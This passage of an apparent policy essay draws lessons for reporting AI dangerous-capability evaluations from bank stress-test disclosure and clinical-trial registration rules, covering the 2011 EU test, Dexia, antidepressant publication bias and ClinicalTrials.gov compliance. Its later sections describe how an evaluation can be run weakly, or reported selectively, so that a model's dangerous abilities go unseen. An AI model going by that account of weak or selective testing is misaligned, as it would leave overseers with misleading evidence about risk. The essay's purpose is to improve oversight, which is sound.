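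The 2011 test covered more of the risk from government debt by requiring banks to set aside money against debt held outside their trading accounts too, up to about 15% of the value of the lowest-rated bonds not yet in default. But the scenario still reflected the EU's commitment to prevent a member state from defaulting. The European Banking Authority acknowledged in its executive summary that the test didn't directly capture every possible outcome of the debt crisis.

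Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, ended the 2011 test's hypothetical recession with a capital ratio above 10%, twice the pass mark. Less than three months later, the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it.

A harsher recession in the test might not have exposed Dexia's weakness, because the test measured capital and Dexia's immediate problem was that lenders had stopped giving it short-term funding. Schuermann notes that banks typically run short of cash long before they run short of capital. A reader with 3,400 facts about Dexia's capital, loans and investments could still have missed the risk that it would lose its funding.

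Schuermann reports that none of the 25 Spanish banks in the 2011 test had to raise capital as a result, although five fell below the pass mark. A separate exercise in 2012 found that seven Spanish banking groups needed a total of €57 billion in capital.

Schuermann cites research by Acharya, Engle and Pierret, who blame optimistic profit forecasts more than mild scenarios. In the 2011 test, 42% of the banks expected to earn enough during the recession to cover all their losses, compared with 16% in the American test of 2009. The bank in the example above ended at 6% because it earned €7 billion. If it had earned €5 billion in the same recession, it would have ended at 4% and failed.

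The banks made these forecasts themselves in 2011. National supervisors and the European Banking Authority challenged them. The authority also capped some income figures, but it relied on the banks and national supervisors for much else. *Banking's Final Exam* adds that the European organisations in charge of the early tests had small staffs and couldn't force a bank to raise capital. Schuermann partly attributes the much larger shortfalls later found in Ireland and Spain to supervisors' use of independent models.

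### Did the extra detail help?

The detail did not make the 2011 results credible. Schuermann calls the disclosures "very rich" but says the shortfall was too small to be believed. He thinks the tests in the US in 2009, Ireland in 2011 and Spain in 2012 succeeded because they were open and their results were believable.

But readers who rejected the verdict could still use the data. Suppose the invented bank holds €4 billion of one government's bonds, and its losses include 15% of their value, or €0.6 billion. An investor who expects those bonds to lose half their value can add another €1.4 billion of losses. The bank then ends at 4.6% and fails. To work this out, she needs to know the size of the bank's holding, which a list of banks that passed wouldn't include.

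The prospect of publication also changed what banks did. Based on their accounts at the end of 2010, 20 banks would have fallen short in the 2011 test, by a total of about €25 billion. The supervisors let them count capital raised by the end of April, and banks in the test raised about €50 billion. The authority published results both with and without the new capital, so readers could distinguish banks that had been sound all along from banks that had just received help. This mattered especially for the three Irish banks, whose average capital ratio in the test was –0.1% without the new capital and 9.8% with it.

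### Which published facts moved prices?

Economists use event studies to find out whether investors learned anything from a publication. They estimate how a bank's shares would normally have moved, given what the whole market did that day, then subtract that estimate from the actual movement. If the shares fell by 5% when they would normally have fallen by 2%, the "abnormal return" is –3%. A large abnormal return just after publication suggests investors learned something new.

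Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, applied this method to the 19 American banks tested in 2009. Investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Banks with larger capital gaps had more negative abnormal returns, after allowing for an estimate of what investors expected. Investors would therefore have learned little from a list of passes and failures, but they did learn from the size of each gap. With only 19 banks, though, the study can't estimate the strength of the effect very precisely.

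Petrella and Resti studied the 2011 European stress test results and found that investors treated them as relevant and hadn't been able to predict them. Prices reflected more than the historical data released with the results. They also found that banks' holdings of government debt affected the market's reaction when considered alone, but not significantly after accounting for other factors. One possible reason is that supervisors had already published such holdings in 2010, so some of the information was old.

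If one bank's shares rise by 3% and another's fall by 3%, the average change is zero, even though investors learned something about both. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, therefore measured the size of abnormal returns regardless of direction. Around the publication of American results, these returns were larger than usual and investors traded more shares. The effect seemed stronger for riskier banks and those with more debt.

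In the United States, stress test results can also affect how much a bank may pay its shareholders, so its share price might rise simply because investors expect a bigger dividend. In *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements*, Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) compared the reactions of different kinds of assets to separate this effect from what investors learned about banks' resilience. They found that investors valued the results for both reasons.

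Heitz and Wheeler say the wider research is mixed on whether stress tests inform investors. A price movement also shows that investors took a result seriously, but not that the result was right. For example, investors who bought Dexia's shares because of its July 2011 stress-test ratio would have been reacting to new information, but they would have lost most of their money.

### The case against full disclosure

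*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) supports disclosure overall because it promotes financial stability, but describes several ways disclosure can do harm.

Publishing stress test results can stop banks from sharing risks. The economists Goldstein and Leitner model this effect, which an invented example can illustrate. Four banks each need €1 billion to survive and can raise it only by selling their assets. The assets are worth €1.6 billion, €1.2 billion, €0.8 billion and €0.6 billion, but neither the banks nor the buyers know which bank holds which assets. Buyers will pay each bank the average, €1.05 billion, so all four survive. If the supervisor publishes each value, the two banks whose assets are worth less than €1 billion fail.

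Secrecy doesn't always help. If the four banks' values are €1.4 billion, €1.1 billion, €0.7 billion and €0.4 billion, the average is only €0.9 billion and every bank fails. A supervisor who knew the values could announce that the first three had passed and the fourth had failed. The three that passed would survive, because their average is about €1.07 billion. In this case, announcing only pass or fail saves more banks than either full disclosure or silence, because it hides how weak the third bank is.

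Publication may also discourage private research, because investors who expect the supervisor to publish its findings have less reason to study banks themselves. Supervisors then learn less from market prices. Flannery and colleagues looked for this effect in the US and found no evidence of it. After publication began, more analysts followed the tested banks, but their forecasts became neither more accurate on average nor closer to each other. Goldstein and Sapra also worry that investors may overreact to public news, for example by all pulling out of a bank at once.

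A bank that knows exactly how the test works can choose investments that do well in the test but are risky. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, Goldstein and Sapra recommend keeping the supervisor's models secret so that banks don't "study to the test". But they want detailed figures on each bank's investments, by type, country and maturity, so that outsiders can tell whether the bank chose them to pass the test.

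A test can also become obsolete if nobody updates it. Schuermann gives the example of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large American mortgage companies. From 2002, their regulator used the same two sets of interest-rate shocks every time to decide how much capital they needed. The government had to take over both companies in 2008, after house prices fell.

Schuermann thinks supervisors should disclose in great detail during a crisis and less in normal times, when investors no longer doubt the whole system. He thinks banks themselves should always disclose generously. Others consider any reduction in disclosure dangerous. In 2020, when the Federal Reserve planned not to publish individual banks' results from a test of the effects of Covid-19, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti replied in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that disclosure was "the main point" of such a test.

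### The Federal Reserve's plan to publish its models

The Federal Reserve has recently moved away from Goldstein and Sapra's advice to keep the models secret. In October 2025, it posted a proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, and invited comments on the models. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* explains that the plan covers the models' equations, variables and assumptions. The Federal Reserve would also invite public comment on each year's scenarios, and on any important change to the models, before using them. Michelle Bowman, its Vice Chair for Supervision, complained that the Federal Reserve had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

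By February 2026, the plan was only partly in effect. The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted final scenarios for that year's test that were much like the ones it had proposed in October. It was accepting comments on the models until 21 February, and it voted to leave banks' test-based capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that took those comments into account. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the 2026 test would follow the approach described in June 2025.

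Banks can argue that they deserve to see the stress-test models because the results determine how much capital they must hold. Publishing them would also let outside economists find mistakes. But if a published model underestimated the risk of one kind of loan, banks would have an incentive to make more of those loans. The Federal Reserve could limit this by changing the models often, though it would have to ask for comments each time.

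### How far the comparison with AI holds

Assessments of AI models lack most of what makes bank stress tests comparable. Banks in a stress test all face the same hypothetical recession, while AI developers choose their own threats, tests and thresholds. Shared benchmarks such as SecureBio's virology test come closest to a common scenario, but developers have used different versions of that test.

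Supervisors also oversee the bank tests, though to varying degrees. In the European tests, the banks did many of the calculations and supervisors then challenged them. AI developers usually both do the calculations and reach the verdict. Outside evaluators check some of the work, but mostly on terms the developer has agreed to. The Irish and Spanish cases suggest that an independent test can produce a very different answer, which supports outside testing more than it supports longer reports.

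Banks' accounts are also fairly standardized, though less than they appear to be. In 2011, the European Banking Authority found that banks gave widely differing estimates of the risk of the same kind of loan in the same country. AI developers don't have even a rough equivalent of the capital ratio, and there is no agreed way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a score of 46% on a virology test.

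Market scrutiny is the hardest part of bank stress testing to reproduce for AI risk assessments. Investors who misread a bank's results lose money, so they have a reason to study 3,400 data points. An AI company's value probably depends much more on its sales than on its virology scores, so we would learn little from an event study of system cards about whether readers understood the risk. Mistakes about banks also tend to come to light sooner than mistakes about AI models. The mistakes about Ireland's banks came to light within months.

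Some of the arguments for secrecy also don't apply to AI. AI developers don't pool the risk of catastrophe the way the four invented banks pooled their assets, so hiding which model is dangerous doesn't make that model safer. AI has no close equivalent of a bank run either, since a model doesn't become more dangerous when cautious customers leave it. But the worry about studying to the test applies fully, and Goldstein and Sapra's compromise suits AI quite well if the test's questions are the part kept secret.

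Despite these differences, the 2009 results are a reason to publish how far a model was from a threshold. The government bond example is a reason to report scores with and without refusals, so that readers can replace an assumption they reject. A warning like the one on page 18 of the 2010 report belongs in the opening summary, because readers can discount a result if they know the test left out the main danger.

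Supervisors also find it easier to reveal a problem when they can do something about it. Schuermann argues that without a credible government backstop, they may avoid harsh scenarios for fear of what they will find. AI developers may face a similar temptation. Anthropic was able to publish alarming cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview while limiting the model to selected partners. A company that needs the revenue from a general release and has no stronger safeguards ready has more reason to choose a test that is less likely to reveal problems.

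Researchers could measure the value of AI summaries without a stock market. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* compares the credit ratings that different agencies gave the same banks between 2009 and 2019, and finds that the agencies disagreed less after American stress test results were published. Researchers could similarly ask a dozen independent experts to estimate a model's risk before and after reading its system card. If their estimates moved closer together, the card was probably informative, although the experts could all agree and still be wrong, as with Dexia.

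## What do clinical trial reporting rules show?

Companies and universities run their own clinical trials, and for decades they could choose which results to publish, whereas banking supervisors usually publish a result for every bank they test. Legislators in the US and Europe have since required researchers to register many trials in advance and report the results in a set format. Other researchers have measured compliance with these rules.

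### The missing antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the US must submit its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Effectiveness of antidepressants* explains that the FDA's files cover every trial a company registered as evidence for approval, including those it never published. Companies also have less room to manipulate the analysis in these files. Researchers can therefore use the files to see what is missing from medical journals.

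*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews with published results for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged that about half the trials showed the drug worked.

| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
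|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The drugs' effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether researchers had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journal editors had rejected them.

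*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the comparison to 105 trials. It found ten negative trials that were reported as positive because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Another five negative trials had abstracts that concluded the treatment was effective. A doctor who read only the abstract would have been misled, and someone who reads only the opening summary of a system card can be misled in much the same way.

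### What the American rules require

Trial registers exist to make selective reporting of outcomes visible. Before a trial starts, the researchers list the outcomes they plan to measure, and a public database stores the list with its date. Anyone can later compare that list with the outcomes the researchers report.

Section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires researchers to register many American trials and submit their results to the national register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last patient's final check-up for the main outcome. For years people disagreed about which trials the Act covered, as DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) explain in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. This confused researchers and made it hard for outsiders to check who was complying. The government settled most of the question with a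 "Final Rule", published in 2016 and in force from 2017, which tied the legal criteria to particular fields in the register. California could face a similar dispute over what SB 53 means by "results".

A results entry has fixed fields. Gottfried, in *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*, lists them as participant flow (how many people joined each group and how many finished), baseline characteristics, outcomes, statistical tests and adverse events. The trial in which Hong and colleagues gave laboratory novices access to AI wasn't a drug trial, but its main result shows how little space most of these fields need:

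| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participant flow | 153 people: 77 with AI and the internet, 76 with only the internet |
| Baseline | Little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates |
| Primary outcome | Completed all three core tasks: 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without |
| Statistical analysis | Completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

A reader can check the 0.79 with a calculator and see how few people finished, whatever the accompanying press release claims.

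When the outcome is an average, the entry also needs a measure of spread. Suppose an antidepressant lowers patients' scores on a depression scale by an average of ten points, a placebo lowers them by eight, and the company announces that its drug did better. If each group had 100 patients and a standard deviation of eight points in the changes, the standard error of the difference is 8 × √(2/100), or about 1.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about –0.2 to 4.2, so the drug may have done no better than the placebo. The reader needs only the two averages, standard deviations and group sizes to work this out.

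DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research that found results on ClinicalTrials.gov to be in many respects more complete than the journal articles about the same trials. Writers choose what to include in an article, but on a form they have to answer questions they might have preferred to skip.

### Did researchers comply?

DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole register and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Researchers had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%).

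Companies complied better than universities and other non-industry sponsors, even though they have the most obvious motive to hide a bad result. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Organisations that ran many trials did far better than those that ran few. Many of the missing results therefore probably reflect a lack of staff or interest. In *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, the campaign group TranspariMED suggests that deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities, where researchers have little career incentive to report a treatment that failed. There is some evidence that companies differ, since their overdue trials were more likely than non-industry ones to stay unreported.

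The FDA can fine an organisation more than $10,000 a day for each unreported trial. For the 1,523 trials without results in September 2019, that would have come to more than $15 million a day. But the FDA has apparently never imposed a fine. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and only eight formal ones by April 2026. The penalties column on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page is empty. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA refused campaigners' petition for fines but agreed to publish its preliminary notices. In October 2026, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

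The FDA's few formal notices seem to have led some companies to submit missing results. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes the first notice, which went to Acceleron Pharma in 2021 over a cancer drug the company had abandoned. Acceleron had published the results behind a paywall but added them to the register only after the FDA threatened penalties. Ocugen, whose dry-eye drug had failed its main test, also submitted its results after a notice.

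In March 2026, the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to disclose their trial results. It estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting law had no results in the register. TranspariMED cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, partly because the FDA didn't disclose the period it examined, as King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes. The register also keeps confidential some information that can determine whether the law applies to a trial. DeVito and colleagues excluded trials when that information would have been decisive, to avoid wrongly accusing anyone.

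Reporting has improved even without fines. According to the tracker figures in Worst Pills, Best Pills, the share of due trials with results rose from 63.8% in September 2019 to 77.4% in February 2024. In 2026, 21.5% were missing results, which implies that about 78.5% had them. Because these figures include late results, some of the rise may reflect the extra time researchers have had to report. The first trials under the Final Rule came due in January 2018, so no results were more than two years late in 2019.

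Outsiders can produce such figures because the register has a fixed deadline and machine-readable fields. The law also makes organisations responsible for their own entries. If an organisation enters a wrong date that makes a trial look overdue, it has broken the law even if the trial wasn't overdue.

### Outcomes that changed without notice

Registration does little good if nobody compares the plan with the published report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared the two for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Each trial took one to seven hours to check.

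The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 outcomes that the researchers hadn't planned and didn't identify as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting.

This matters because the more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will look favourable by chance. The trials had about 14 planned outcomes each. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one of 14 independent outcomes, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Real outcomes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the results will often find a favourable one. An AI developer that ran 14 tests could similarly build its summary around the most reassuring result.

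Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, and some editors seemed not to understand the rules. Yet all five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a standard for reporting trials. CONSORT is the best-known example of the medical standards that STREAM cites as a model. An AI company's promise to follow STREAM might also mean little unless someone checked that the company kept it.

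The researchers did not judge why the changes were made or whether they affected patients. They accepted that there are often good reasons to change an outcome, and they counted an outcome as correctly reported if the article openly declared the change. Authors did this for only 13.7% of the new outcomes, although it would have taken a sentence or two.

Many researchers also register trials late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that reached their main completion date between 2014 and 2017, though the law may not have covered all of them. Researchers registered only 64% in advance. For the rest, a reader can't rule out that someone chose the outcomes after seeing some of the data.

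### Summaries for patients

EU Regulation 536/2014, which took effect in January 2022, requires a trial's sponsor to publish a lay summary within 12 months, as *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* explains. The summary is for patients, who can't be expected to interpret a standard deviation, and it appears alongside the technical results.

An annex to the Regulation lists ten things the summary must contain, including who ran the trial and why, who took part, the side effects and how often they occurred, the overall results, any plans for follow-up trials, and where to find more information. The sponsor can choose the wording but must cover all ten, so it has to report side effects even when the results were good.

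Patients may not understand the plain language summaries written for them. Doralt, Keohane and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Development of Plain Language Summaries of Clinical Trial Results*, describe how the drug company Takeda prepares its summaries. They found that staff, who normally write in highly technical language, needed time to learn to write plainly. *Recommended characteristics and processes for writing lay summaries of healthcare evidence* reviewed 79 documents and found that 78% advised against jargon, while 30% recommended a reading test, presumably one that scores word and sentence length. Only 20% suggested naming the trial's funder or sponsor, which a patient might find more useful than shorter words. These percentages show what advisers believe, but they don't show which summaries patients understood.

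Sponsors also have to publish the summary. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, reports that sponsors in Europe published only 48% of results within the legal time limit, and that the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures. If sponsors publish both versions together, patients will often have to wait too.

A lay summary of the invented virology test could cover the same kinds of subject in a few lines:

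> We tested whether the model can explain failed virology experiments as well as an expert. It was right 46% of the time, compared with 50% for twelve virologists. It refused to answer in 80 of 1,000 attempts and might otherwise have matched them. We will test it again without refusals. We make this model and ran the test ourselves. The full results are in section 4.

Someone who has never heard of elicitation could follow this, and a specialist could go to section 4 to dispute it.

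### What AI developers could borrow

Registration is the easiest practice to copy. STREAM already asks developers whether they registered in advance what would change their conclusion. They could also register which tests they will run, the number of questions in each, the cut-offs and how they will count refusals, then publish the dated list with the results. In the invented virology test, this would remove any suspicion that the developer chose the rule on refusals that produced the better result.

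The rule that Goldacre and colleagues applied lets researchers change anything as long as they disclose the change. This addresses much of the objection developers may raise that their tests change too quickly for this kind of reporting. Anthropic came close to following the rule when it changed how it ran SecureBio's virology test and published scores from both methods for two older models.

Registration would need one adjustment for AI. Researchers who register a drug trial on time don't yet know its result, but an AI developer may test several unfinished versions of a model during training. It may therefore have a good idea of the final version's score before it registers a cut-off. The developer should either register before the first of these tests or list the earlier results.

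Fixed fields would also suit AI, and tracking them would take much less work than tracking trials, since only a few companies build the most advanced models. Developers might still fill in the fields badly, as they did with the EU's template for training data. ClinicalTrials.gov reduces this problem by reviewing entries for quality. Someone would have to review AI entries too, and send back vague ones, such as an entry saying that the model "may" have had tools.

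### Where the comparison fails

A drug company usually wants to show that its product does something, so a small or careless trial can cost it a sale by missing a real benefit. A careless test helps an AI developer when it misses a real danger, because the developer usually wants to show that its model can't do something. If AI rules copied the medical ones exactly, a developer could register a weak test, run it as planned, report it on time and still mislead readers. To prevent this, the registration would also have to state how hard the developer would try to draw out the model's abilities, such as the number of attempts and the token limit.

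Side effects are a closer medical parallel, since a drug company would prefer not to find any. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 300 people given it in a trial will be seriously harmed. The company could then report every field honestly, and the drug would still look safe.

The deadline for AI reports also has to be earlier than for drug trials, at the model's release, as it is under SB 53. A drug doesn't change after its trial, and doctors may prescribe it for decades, so results published a year later are still useful. OpenAI published its cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra only two months apart, so a one-year deadline would give readers results for a model that its developer had already replaced, perhaps several times. Reporting at release means developers write under pressure, which is an argument for a short form that testers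 can fill in as they work.

Clinical trials can also measure outcomes that matter in themselves, such as whether a patient survived, whereas an AI model's virology score matters only as evidence about a much larger danger. The developer still has to explain in prose how the score relates to that danger.

The FDA's archive is the hardest thing to reproduce for AI. Turner and colleagues could show that 23 trials were unpublished because the FDA had a record of them. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice must send the AI Office all relevant evaluation results, so a similar study of AI might be possible if the Office released its files. California collects no such record for released models. If a developer there doesn't report a test because it dislikes the score, outside researchers have no list of tests that would reveal the omission.
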